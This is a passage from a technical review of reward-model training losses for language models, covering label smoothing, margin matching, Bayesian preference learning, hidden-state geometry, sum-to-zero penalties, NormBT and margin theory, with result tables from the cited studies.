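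They then looked for properties of a pair that predict this difference. How strongly people preferred the chosen response was the best predictor on Community Alignment and the second best on PRISM, after the identity of the language models that wrote the responses. In PRISM, the probability on training pairs rose steadily with preference strength, while the probability on new pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise pairs on which they can safely widen the gap. They argue that an ideal reward model would instead learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones.

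The models also memorised exceptions to crude rules. For example, they tended to score longer responses higher, and they often misranked new pairs in which people had preferred a very short answer. After training on such a pair, they ranked it correctly more often, but their general bias towards length did not weaken.

Accuracy on new pairs fell as memorisation set in. Between one pass over the data and three, it dropped from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

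The study measures associations, so it does not establish that one caused the other. Nobody retrained the models with a bounded gap to see whether accuracy recovered. The measure uses probabilities instead of rankings, so a pair whose probability rises from 70% when new to 95% after training counts as partly memorised, although both models rank it correctly.

The PRISM models were trained with a required margin of up to 1 that grew with the users' ratings, which would by itself widen the gaps on strong preferences. The Community Alignment models showed the same pattern without a margin, so the standard loss is enough to produce it. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the margin made the pattern worse.

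### Label smoothing

The simplest way to make the best gap finite is to stop treating the label as certain. Label smoothing gives the recorded winner a target probability of 1 − ε and the loser ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g)

Since log σ(−g) = log σ(g) − g, this equals

L = −log σ(g) + εg, push = (1 − ε) − σ(g)

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty εg, where g is the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. It is lowest when σ(g) = 1 − ε, which gives a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε). Training widens the gap when it is smaller than this and narrows it when it is larger.

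| ε | Target probability | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

No single value of ε is right for every pair. For a pair with a 70% majority, the correct gap is 0.85. With ε = 0.1, a single vote pulls the gap to 2.20, which is too wide but finite. If the network pools many labels, smoothing lowers the average target probability to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the gap settles at 0.66, which is too narrow.

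The formula may also explain why soft labels and margins worked well together on the strongest preferences. If a margin m is inside the sigmoid in both terms, the best gap becomes m + log((1 − ε)/ε), so clear preferences still get wider gaps than slight ones, but every gap has a limit.

The derivation comes from *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Its reward model takes both responses as input and predicts the letter A or B, so g is the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two letters. The model first learns to write responses without preference labels, then trains on 400,000 labelled pairs with ε = 0.1. In a 3-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised the RewardBench score from 82.1 to 83.6 and accuracy on pairs like the training data from 68.4% to 70.6%.

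Both gains are modest relative to the sampling error. The second test has only 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wang, Gan and colleagues also varied ε in an 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on RewardBench was highest at ε = 0.1 (a best gap of 2.20), while accuracy on pairs like the training data was highest at ε = 0.01 (a best gap of 4.60). Values above 0.1 lowered accuracy on both tests. The pattern makes sense if wide gaps help a model fit its own dataset but transfer less well, though the difference on the smaller test could be chance.

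The evidence is less direct for ordinary reward models, which score one response at a time, because the study didn't use label smoothing in any of them. In the plain A-or-B model without the first training stage, conventional label smoothing raised the RewardBench score by only 0.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.2 at 3 billion.

### Labels that soften during training

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, needs no fixed ε. Each pass updates the model with the data and then updates the data with the model, so the model's predictions gradually turn the hard labels into soft ones.

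The method relies on frequent comparisons moving the scores faster than rare ones do. In the three-response example, each pass contains 1,000 updates for the first pair, and its gap soon approaches the right value. The other pair gets only one update, so the model's prediction for it stays close to 0.5. Its label then moves towards 0.5 too, and training stops widening the gap before it grows large. Zhu and colleagues show that the method learns the true preferences for pairs with many comparisons and in effect ignores the rest. They report that it improves reward training both in such simulations and with neural networks.

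Ignoring rare comparisons discards useful information, because most of them are right. In the example, the single comparison favours the better response 73% of the time. Almost every pair in a typical preference dataset is compared only once, so the benefit depends on whether the network treats similar pairs as repeated evidence about the same question.

### Target probabilities from rated strength

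Preference strength can set a separate target for each pair. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, take the difference d between the two responses' ratings and use σ(γd) as the target probability, where γ is a constant that they tune on validation data. The push is

σ(γd) − σ(g)

which is zero at g = γd. With γ = 0.3, for example, a rating difference of 3 gives a target of 71% and a best gap of 0.9, while a difference of 9 gives 94% and 2.7. A required margin of 2.7, by contrast, would keep pushing the gap wider after it reached 2.7.

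Kim and colleagues trained Gemma reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. The models' scores are from RewardBench, including its fifth section, which consists of older test sets.

| Model | Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Bradley-Terry | 63.6 | 94.4 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
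| 2B | Margin matching | 65.7 | 96.1 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
| 7B | Bradley-Terry | 73.3 | 96.9 | 64.7 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| 7B | Margin matching | 74.6 | 96.1 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

The average rose for both sizes, but Reasoning went up by 4.5 points in the smaller model and down by 6.1 in the larger one. A general benefit from smaller gaps would not explain why Reasoning rose in one model and fell in the other. The 4.5-point gain on the older test sets is more relevant to over-confidence, because annotators often disagree on the pairs in those sets.

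Kim and colleagues also measured calibration, but on policies they had trained with DPO rather than on these reward models. DPO defines an implicit score from how much training has changed the probability of a response. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. On the older test sets, it fell from 0.198 with ordinary DPO to 0.097 with margin matching. The ordinary model was over-confident in some groups and under-confident in others, so the improvement did not come simply from shrinking every gap.

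In the same experiments, DPO's average gap on validation pairs rose sharply during the third pass, as the quality of the policy's answers dropped. With margin matching, the gap stayed moderate and quality continued to rise. A finite target gap alone did not improve scores on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Margin matching scored 7.53 and ordinary DPO 7.40, while uniform label smoothing scored 7.12 with ε at either 0.1 or 0.2. IPO, a relative of DPO that also has a finite target gap, scored 6.50. The benefit of margin matching seems to have come from matching the target gap to each pair.

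They also removed pairs with small rating differences and trained with ordinary DPO on the rest. On SHP, whose preferences come from noisy Reddit votes, this raised the MT-bench score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08. On UltraFeedback, which uses cleaner ratings from GPT-4, it lowered the score from 7.40 to 7.07 or less. Weak preferences therefore hurt training on SHP but helped on UltraFeedback. Liu, Pan and colleagues similarly found that reward models learned better when the training set included a certain share of ties, with a label of 0.5 that pulls the gap towards zero.

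### A Bayesian model with a finite best gap

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) starts from the idea that one vote is weak evidence. Its reward model reads several example preferences before scoring a new pair, so users can change its criteria without retraining. For each response, the model outputs a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The outputs for the two responses together define a probability distribution over the share of people who would prefer the chosen one. The score gap g sets the distribution's mean, σ(g), and the evidence sets how narrow it is.

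The loss has one term that rewards agreement with the label and a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a prior distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, Hong and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best solution:

σ(g) = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

so the best gap is log(1 + 1/λ). At λ = 1, the probability is 2/3 and the gap 0.69. This is the textbook Bayesian estimate after one vote, because the uniform prior counts as one earlier vote for each side. At λ = 0.1, the label counts as ten votes, which gives a probability of 92% and a gap of 2.40, close to label smoothing with ε = 0.1.

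In the main version, the penalty weakens as the number of example preferences grows. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, the best gap is log 161 ≈ 5.08, or a probability of 99.4%, so a finite optimum can still allow very high confidence. The proof also assumes that each pair's outputs can vary independently, but a real network shares weights between pairs.

Hong and colleagues tested the penalty by reversing the preference in some examples and counting how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. If 30% of the examples are reversed, an ideal model would follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. They call the average deviation from this ideal a calibration error, but unlike the usual calibration error, it compares these two percentages and does not use the predicted probabilities.

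| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian, constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian, weakening penalty | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Without the penalty, the best gap is infinite again and the Bayesian model does no better than one trained with the standard loss, so the improvement comes from the penalty. This test counts only which response scores higher, and rescaling the scores would not change that, so the penalty must have changed what the network learned.

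The Bayesian model followed mixed examples better but showed no clear gain in ordinary accuracy. Given 64 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.8% on RM-Bench, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across four runs. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained with the standard loss scored 70.2% without any examples.

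## How the gap grows inside the network

Hard labels cause training to keep widening the score gap, but a wider gap lowers accuracy only if it changes how the network ranks new responses. Two studies look for that change in the hidden states, the vectors that the final layer turns into scores.

### Weights, lengths and angles

The final layer has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, which gives

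score = |w| × |h| × cos θ

where |w| is the length of the weight vector, |h| is the length of the hidden state and θ is the angle between them. Suppose |w| is 1 and both hidden states in a pair have length 10. If their cosines are 0.2 and −0.1, the scores are 2 and −1, and the gap is 3. Training could double this gap by doubling |w|, by doubling the lengths of the hidden states, or by turning them until the cosines are 0.4 and −0.2.

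Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that |w| contributes very little. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random with variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of coordinates. The expected squared length of w is then H/(H + 1), so |w| starts very close to 1. It stayed there in their models.

Low learning rates help explain why. In a network with 2,048 coordinates, a typical weight in w starts at about 0.02. One pass over the study's 51,200 training pairs takes 400 updates. At the study's highest learning rate, an Adam-type optimiser would move each weight by about 0.000005 per update, or at most 0.002 in total. Even if every weight moved away from zero the whole time, |w| would grow by less than a tenth. The rest of the network learns just as slowly, but it has a billion or more weights in many layers, and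 their small changes add up in the hidden state.

Most of the widening must therefore come from the hidden states. Their lengths can grow without limit, whereas a cosine must stay between −1 and 1. Hong, Lee and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry loss makes the lengths of hidden states vary more widely, and they consider this the main source of over-optimisation in the reward model. By over-optimisation they mean that accuracy rises on data like the training set but not on less familiar data.

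Uneven vector lengths could reverse rankings. A good response with a cosine of 0.2 and a length of 10 scores 2. A worse response with a cosine of 0.15 scores 1.5 at the same length, but 2.4 if an unfamiliar style gives it a length of 16. The study found that the average length in the standard model shifted on unseen data. This mechanism would explain how wide gaps are connected to wrong rankings, which over-confidence alone does not explain.

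### A test with exact labels

Hong, Lee and colleagues tested the idea on prompts from UltraFeedback, each of which comes with four responses from a pool of 17 language models. They used ArmoRM as the gold standard, so the chosen response was always the one it scored higher. The labels therefore contain no noise by ArmoRM's standard, so memorised labelling errors cannot explain the results.

The reward models trained on two of the four responses to each training prompt. Four test sets then varied what was new:

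| Test set | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Seen in training | The other two from the same pool of models |
| New prompts | Unseen | All four from the same pool |
| New response models | Seen in training | Four from models outside the pool |
| Both new | Unseen | Four from models outside the pool |

The outside models were small versions of Gemma 2, OLMo 2, SmolLM2 and Mistral. The reward models started from Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion), with four random seeds each.

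The study compared the standard Bradley-Terry loss with four alternatives. The one that most directly tests wider gaps adds a pointwise cross-entropy term, which also pushes the chosen score above zero and the rejected score below it. When the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one −1.5, the combined push on the gap is 0.23, nearly five times the standard push of 0.047. When those scores are reversed, the combined push is 1.77, less than twice the standard push. Hong, Lee and colleagues expected this loss to spread the hidden states further and generalise worse.

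One alternative, hinge loss, limits the gap. Another normalises the scores to remove the effect of hidden-state length. The last, the paper's own method, is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty when the scores in a batch do not sum to zero.

For three of the test sets, the study reports Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order. The table converts τ to pairwise accuracy and averages over the four base models.

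| Loss | In-domain | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| With pointwise term | 82.9 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| Hinge | 83.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Normalised scores | 81.0 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| With sum-to-zero penalty | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 79.0 |

As predicted, the pointwise term lowered accuracy for every base model on every test set. But accuracy fell by 0.9 points even on the in-domain set, and by only 0.4 to 0.6 points more when the response models were new. Over-optimisation should leave in-domain accuracy intact, so most of the drop seems to come from a poorer fit to the task in general.

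The other results give the theory mixed support. If unlimited gaps were the main problem, hinge loss should have helped. But on responses from new models, it did better than the standard loss for both Llama models, worse for both Qwen models, and slightly worse on average. Normalised scores did worst everywhere, so Hong, Lee and colleagues conclude that hidden-state length carries information the model needs. They recommend gently restraining the length instead of removing it.

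The penalty beat the standard loss in 15 of 16 comparisons. Its advantage was largest when both the prompts and the response models were new, averaging 0.75 points. It was 1.1 and 1.2 points for the two 3-billion-parameter models and close to zero for the smaller Qwen model. With tens of thousands of test pairs, sampling error is small, but the study does not report how much accuracy varied between seeds.

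Accuracy hardly changed on new prompts, but under the standard loss it fell by about 5 points on responses from new models. The study suggests that unfamiliar style may be the cause. The new responses may also be closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank even for a reward model that generalises perfectly. They all come from small recent models, while the training pool ranges from Pythia-12B to GPT-4.

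### When the pointwise term helped

The same pointwise term had done well a year earlier. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* for Eurus-RM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They applied it only to pairs from UltraInteract, their dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss for general conversation and safety. The scores below are from RewardBench.

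| Loss on the UltraInteract pairs | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry only | 78.3 | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Pointwise only | 80.8 | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Both | 82.4 | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 |

Adding the pointwise term raised the Reasoning score by 9.5 points. On AutoJ, a benchmark that measures agreement with human judges, the term raised the code and mathematics scores by about 3 points each but lowered the overall score from 65.0 to 64.5.

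The labels probably explain why the two studies disagree. In UltraInteract, every chosen answer is correct and every rejected answer is incorrect, so a score of zero can mark the same boundary for every prompt. Hong, Lee and colleagues paired two random responses, and the chosen one was only the better of the two. When both are good, the pointwise term still pushes the worse one's score below zero. This may also be why cross-entropy came last in the Skywork comparison.

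The pointwise test therefore changes both the width of the gap and the meaning of zero, so its failure on relative preferences and its success on reasoning are both weak evidence about whether wide gaps help or hurt. Yuan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the absolute level of the scores. When they trained policies directly on preferences with three methods, the gap widened under all three, but only DPO let the chosen answers' implicit scores fall below zero, and it produced the weakest policy. Three methods are too few to establish the cause, but the width of the gap did not distinguish the weakest policy from the two better ones.

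### What a sum-to-zero penalty can limit

Hong, Lee and colleagues describe their penalty as a restraint on scores of abnormally large size. The printed formula does something else. Leaving out constant factors, it is

penalty = λS²

where S is the sum of all the chosen and rejected scores in the batch and λ sets the strength. Its derivative with respect to any single score is 2λS. This number is the same for every score in the batch, whether high or low, chosen or rejected. If S is positive, the penalty pushes all the scores down equally, and the gap between any two of them stays the same.

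A batch of two pairs, one scored 50 and −50 and the other 2 and −2, has no penalty because the scores sum to zero, even though one gap is 100. If the pairs were instead scored 3 and 2, and 2 and 1, both gaps would be only 1, but the scores would sum to 8 and the penalty would be 64λ. The penalty as printed affects all scores equally, but the gradient stated in the paper does not follow from the printed formula and does not show this effect.

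*Helping or Herding?* (2023) used an earlier version of the penalty only to stop reward models from shifting all their scores for a prompt by an arbitrary constant. The Bradley-Terry loss allows such shifts, which make it meaningless to take the lowest or middle score from several models, because each may have shifted its scores by a different amount. The penalty is (a + b)² for each pair, where a is the chosen response's score and b the rejected one's. It depends only on the sum of the two scores, so it does not limit the difference between them either.

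The batch version is looser still. Over many random batches of N pairs, the average of S² is

N²m² + Nv

where m is the mean of a + b over all pairs and v is its variance. The penalty mainly pulls the overall average score to zero. It also makes the scores' level more similar from prompt to prompt, but with 128 pairs in a batch this effect is 128 times weaker than in the per-pair version, relative to the pull on the average.

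The benefit must then come indirectly, if the code matches the formula. Centring the scores may shorten the hidden states. The score layer in this study has no constant term, so the network can shift all its scores only by shifting the hidden states along the weight vector. With |w| near 1, an average score of −8 means that the hidden states extend, on average, about 8 units in the opposite direction to the weight vector, which adds length without helping to rank responses. Removing this shared component could make the lengths steadier. The network might also reduce S by shrinking all its hidden states, which would narrow the gaps as a side effect. Recording the distribution of gaps with and without the penalty would help distinguish these possibilities.

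The penalty did change the hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues measured their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the vectors spread over. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained with the standard loss, the effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. With the penalty, it was about 33 and 34. Only the standard model's hidden states spread over noticeably fewer directions on the training data than on RM-Bench.

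Tests by other researchers found little benefit from either penalty. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the batch penalty. It scored 72.23 on RewardBench, compared with 72.25 without the penalty. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the per-pair penalty at strengths up to 0.1 in a reward model for images and text, and left it out of their default configuration.

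### Less reward for style, and shorter answers

Hong, Lee and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare the official 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with versions they trained from the same base model and preference data, using three strengths of the penalty.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (official model) | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
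| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The paper emphasises the hard part, where accuracy rises by almost 8 points, but accuracy on the easy part falls by 6.5 points and the overall score stays the same. Style favours the worse answer in the hard part, the better answer in the easy part and neither in the normal part. A model that only gave style less weight would therefore gain on the hard part, lose on the easy part and stay level on the normal part, which is close to what happened. Accuracy on the normal part fell slightly, which gives no sign that the model became better at judging substance.

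Still, the change is steady as λ rises, so it is unlikely to come from chance or a difference from Skywork's training setup. Reducing a style bias can also be worthwhile in itself, because a policy can exploit the bias.

The reinforcement-learning results fit this reading. Hong, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with RLOO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. In one experiment they trained the reward models on ArmoRM's labels, so ArmoRM could be used to measure the policy's real progress. With the standard reward model, the policy's reward kept rising, but its ArmoRM score levelled off in the second half of training. With the penalty, the ArmoRM score continued to rise.

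The penalty must have caused this difference by changing which answers scored higher or how far apart the scores were. Centring the scores could not have caused it directly, because the study sampled two answers per prompt and used the difference between their scores as the learning signal. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves that signal unchanged.

Another experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares their answers with a reference model's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

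| Policy | Average answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Reward model with penalty (λ = 0.001) | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The "7% increase in win rate" in the abstract is relative. The absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of about one point for the benchmark's 805 prompts. The 39% fall in length is much too large to be chance. The penalty seems to have made the reward model less favourable to long answers, with little or no loss of quality.

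### Far-apart pairs get larger updates

Xie and colleagues look at the hidden states because the distance between those of the chosen and rejected responses affects how much the network learns from the pair, even when the score gap is the same.

The size of an update depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. By the chain rule, this is the push, 1 − σ(g), times the gradient of the gap g. In the final layer the gap is w · (h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the gap with respect to w is therefore h₁ − h₂, and

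size of the final layer's update = (1 − σ(g)) × |h₁ − h₂|

Suppose the model misranks two pairs by 1 point each, so both have a push of 0.73. If the hidden states are 2 units apart in one pair and 20 in the other, the updates are 1.5 and 15. If the model instead ranks the far-apart pair correctly by 1 point, the update is still 5.4, more than three times the update from the misranked close pair.

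This result is exact only for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues assume that responses with similar hidden states also react similarly to changes in the weights. This assumption gives only an upper limit on the update, so a pair whose hidden states are far apart could still produce a small one. In their measurements, however, the gradient did grow with distance among pairs with nearly the same gap. The distance correlated at 0.93 with the size of the gap's full gradient in a Gemma model. In a Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

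Close pairs often need careful judgment. In one RewardBench example, two programs for finding the largest prime factor are identical except that the wrong one checks whether n is prime where it should check j. A refusal and a harmful answer, by contrast, share almost no words. Of the four RewardBench sections, Reasoning had the smallest average distances and the smallest gradients.

### Reweighting by distance

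NormBT, the method Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by

average distance / distance of this pair

NormBT weights each pair by a running average of the distance over recent batches, divided by the pair's own distance. If the average is 11, a pair at distance 2 gets a weight of 5.5 and a pair at distance 20 gets 0.55, so the size of the final layer's update depends only on the push. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by moving hidden states apart just to change the weight. The weighting does not limit how large the gap between the chosen and rejected scores can grow.

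The main comparison used 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a mixture of open preference datasets. In the margin and scaled losses, m was the difference between the two responses' ratings. Label smoothing used ε = 0.1. The scores are from RewardBench.

| Loss | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, Reasoning | Llama 3B, average | Llama 3B, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.2 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 71.7 |
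| Required margin | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 72.5 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| NormBT | 73.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

The paper reports the Llama model's average with the standard loss as 75.24, but its four section scores average 74.70. With that correction, the scaled loss scores slightly higher than the standard loss on both base models, and the required margin scores lower. These differences are small, but they agree with the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, where preference strength also worked better as a weight than as a margin.

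NormBT's advantage is larger and held up in further tests. On the cleaned Skywork data, it raised the average by 1.5 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama. With five random seeds per loss and 40,000 pairs, the average rose by 1.5 points (standard error 0.6) and the Reasoning score by 5.2 points (standard error 2.1). When NormBT and the standard model disagreed on a RewardBench pair, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated among the closest pairs.

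The gains varied on harder benchmarks. One NormBT model scored 34.2 on RewardBench 2 and 59.0 on RM-Bench, while its standard counterpart scored 30.1 and 57.9. Both are weak reward models by current standards, and nobody has reported whether the gain persists in a strong one. NormBT also did better at choosing the best of up to about 400 answers, but the reward model used to score those answers was trained on the same collection of preferences.

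Making hidden states more uniform did not have the same effect. Xie and colleagues added layer normalisation, which standardises each hidden state before the final layer, and the Gemma average stayed at 72.25. This counts against the view that uneven hidden-state lengths are the main problem. The benefit of NormBT seems to come from changing which pairs the network learns from.

Label smoothing did poorly here, although it had helped slightly in the GRAM experiments. Xie and colleagues suggest that it weakens the push on every pair and so hurts close pairs, whose updates are already small. But smoothing removes a larger share of the push on well-ranked pairs. At a gap of 0.2 it lowers the push from 0.45 to 0.35, and at a gap of 3 it turns a push of 0.047 into a slight pull. Since the team also tuned the learning rate for each loss, weaker updates alone don't convincingly explain the poor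 results.

All these models were trained with stochastic gradient descent, which makes each update proportional to the gradient. Most reward models, including Skywork's, use AdamW. Its rescaling does not remove the imbalance between pairs within a batch, but the benefit of correcting that imbalance could differ from the benefit under stochastic gradient descent. NormBT also risks amplifying noise in the data, because two hidden states may be close when the responses are almost equally good and the label carries little information. Xie and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out pairs with identical ratings.

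### How a required margin could make the imbalance worse

A required margin may also do harm through the distance effect. This is an inference from the formulas, since neither study measured it. The table shows the size of the final layer's update from an easy pair with a gap of 3 and a distance of 20, and from a hard pair with a gap of 0.2 and a distance of 2. The NormBT figures use an average distance of 11.

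| Loss | Easy, far-apart pair | Hard, close pair | Easy pair's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Required margin, m = 3 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 84% |
| NormBT | 0.5 | 5.0 | 10% |
| NormBT with required margin, m = 3 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 35% |

Under the standard loss, the small push on the easy pair roughly cancels its advantage in distance. A required margin restores most of that push, so the easy pair dominates. Margins based on preference strength could make easy pairs dominate even more, if strongly preferred responses also tend to differ more from the rejected ones. APLOT instead gives larger margins to pairs with similar hidden states, which might be one reason it did better than a uniform margin.

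Xie and colleagues trained a Gemma model with both NormBT and a margin. Adding the margin lowered the RewardBench average by 1.3 points with NormBT and by 1.0 without it, so correcting for distance did not make the margin harmless. This does not refute the idea, because the margin multiplies the easy pair's update relative to the hard pair's by the same factor of five in both cases. But it may simply be harmful to give easy pairs relatively larger updates, whatever their distance.

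A better test would apply the same margin to only the closest third of the training pairs or only the most distant third, with the two groups matched for their starting gaps. If distance matters, the margin should do more harm on the distant pairs and might help on the close ones. Logging each pair's gradient during training would show whether the distant pairs dominate the updates, as predicted from the table.

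## When margin theory predicts better generalisation

The idea that wider score gaps should help comes from older research on classifiers, where a large margin on the training data often goes with fewer errors on new data. But that research measures the margin relative to the size of the scoring function, so scaling up all the scores does not count as an improvement.

### Score gaps relative to the size of the weights

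The classic case is the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. A reward model works the same way if its hidden states stay fixed and training changes only the final layer. Suppose the hidden state has two features and there are two training pairs. In pair A, the chosen response is higher than the rejected one by 0.5 on the first feature and 1.5 on the second. In pair B, the differences are 1.5 and 0.5.

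| Weights | Gap on pair A | Gap on pair B | Length of weight vector | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0) | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The normalised margin is the smallest score gap in the training set divided by the length of the weight vector. The weights (10, 0) give much wider gaps than (1, 1), but their normalised margin is about a third as large.

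The normalised margin measures how far a new pair can differ from a training pair before the ranking flips. For example, a new pair with feature differences (−0.1, 1.2) is 0.67 away from pair A. The weights (1, 1) rank it correctly with a gap of 1.1, while (10, 0) misrank it with a gap of −1.

An SVM finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. This required margin works only because the SVM also keeps the weights short. Raising it to 3 would triple the weights and leave every ranking unchanged. Without a limit on the weights, hinge loss with m = 3 is already zero at the weights (10, 0), so training would not move them towards (1, 1).

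Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, prove a similar result for ranking with a neural network. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, it is

share of new pairs misranked ≤ share of training pairs with a gap below γ + √(Φ / (γ²n))

where γ is a chosen threshold, n is the number of training pairs, and Φ measures complexity and grows with the product of the layers' squared sizes. If you double the weights of a reward model's last layer, every gap doubles, so γ can double too. But Φ quadruples, and the bound stays the same.

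Jin and colleagues' network estimates how likely a language model's verdict on two answers is to match a human's, so it is not a reward model. They train it with a loss that adjusts the margin γ and penalises large weights. In all 12 combinations of dataset and judge, it misranked fewer pairs than the same network trained with an ordinary ranking loss, by 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The comparison does not separate the effect of the margin from that of the weight penalty, and the theory depends on both. Jin and colleagues also argue that no fixed margin suits every dataset, because noisy labels make a large one unrealistic.

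### The standard loss already favours a large normalised margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the logistic (Bradley-Terry) loss leads to the SVM solution without any required margin. Suppose some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly. The scores then grow without limit, but the direction of the weight vector, which alone determines the rankings, settles down. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

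w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that almost always stays bounded

where ŵ is the SVM's weight vector.

This happens because the push on a well-ranked pair is close to exp(−g), where g is the score gap. A pair with a gap of 5 gets 2.7 times the push of a pair with a gap of 6. Once training has doubled the weights, the gaps are 10 and 12 and the ratio is 7.4. After another doubling, it is 55. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest gaps affect the direction of the weights, and these pairs determine the SVM solution. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that many weight vectors fit the training data and some generalise badly, but gradient descent approaches one with a large margin, for which standard theory predicts few errors.

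In this setting, a required margin inside the sigmoid should not change the final ranking. When gaps are wide, the margin multiplies every pair's gradient by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The closest pairs end up with gaps about 3 points wider, but the weights approach the same direction. This follows because the theorem covers any smooth, decreasing loss whose gradient decays exponentially, and only the decaying part of the loss affects the final direction. The gradients of the focal and temperature losses also decay exponentially.

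Reward models are rarely trained under the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes fixed inputs, but most developers train the whole network. It also assumes plain gradient descent. On a small artificial dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser, a close relative of AdamW, separated the data perfectly but had not reached the SVM solution after two million passes.

Training would also have to last far longer than it usually does. The distance to the SVM direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. The Skywork comparison trained for roughly 1,280 steps, and halving the distance remaining at that point would take about 1.6 million steps in total. The similar scores of several Skywork losses are therefore not evidence that they had reached the same solution.

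Another condition is that some weights rank every pair correctly, which conflicting labels can prevent. When they do, gradient descent typically converges to a single finite solution, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains. Requiring a margin changes that solution, but the theorem gives no reason to expect better generalisation.

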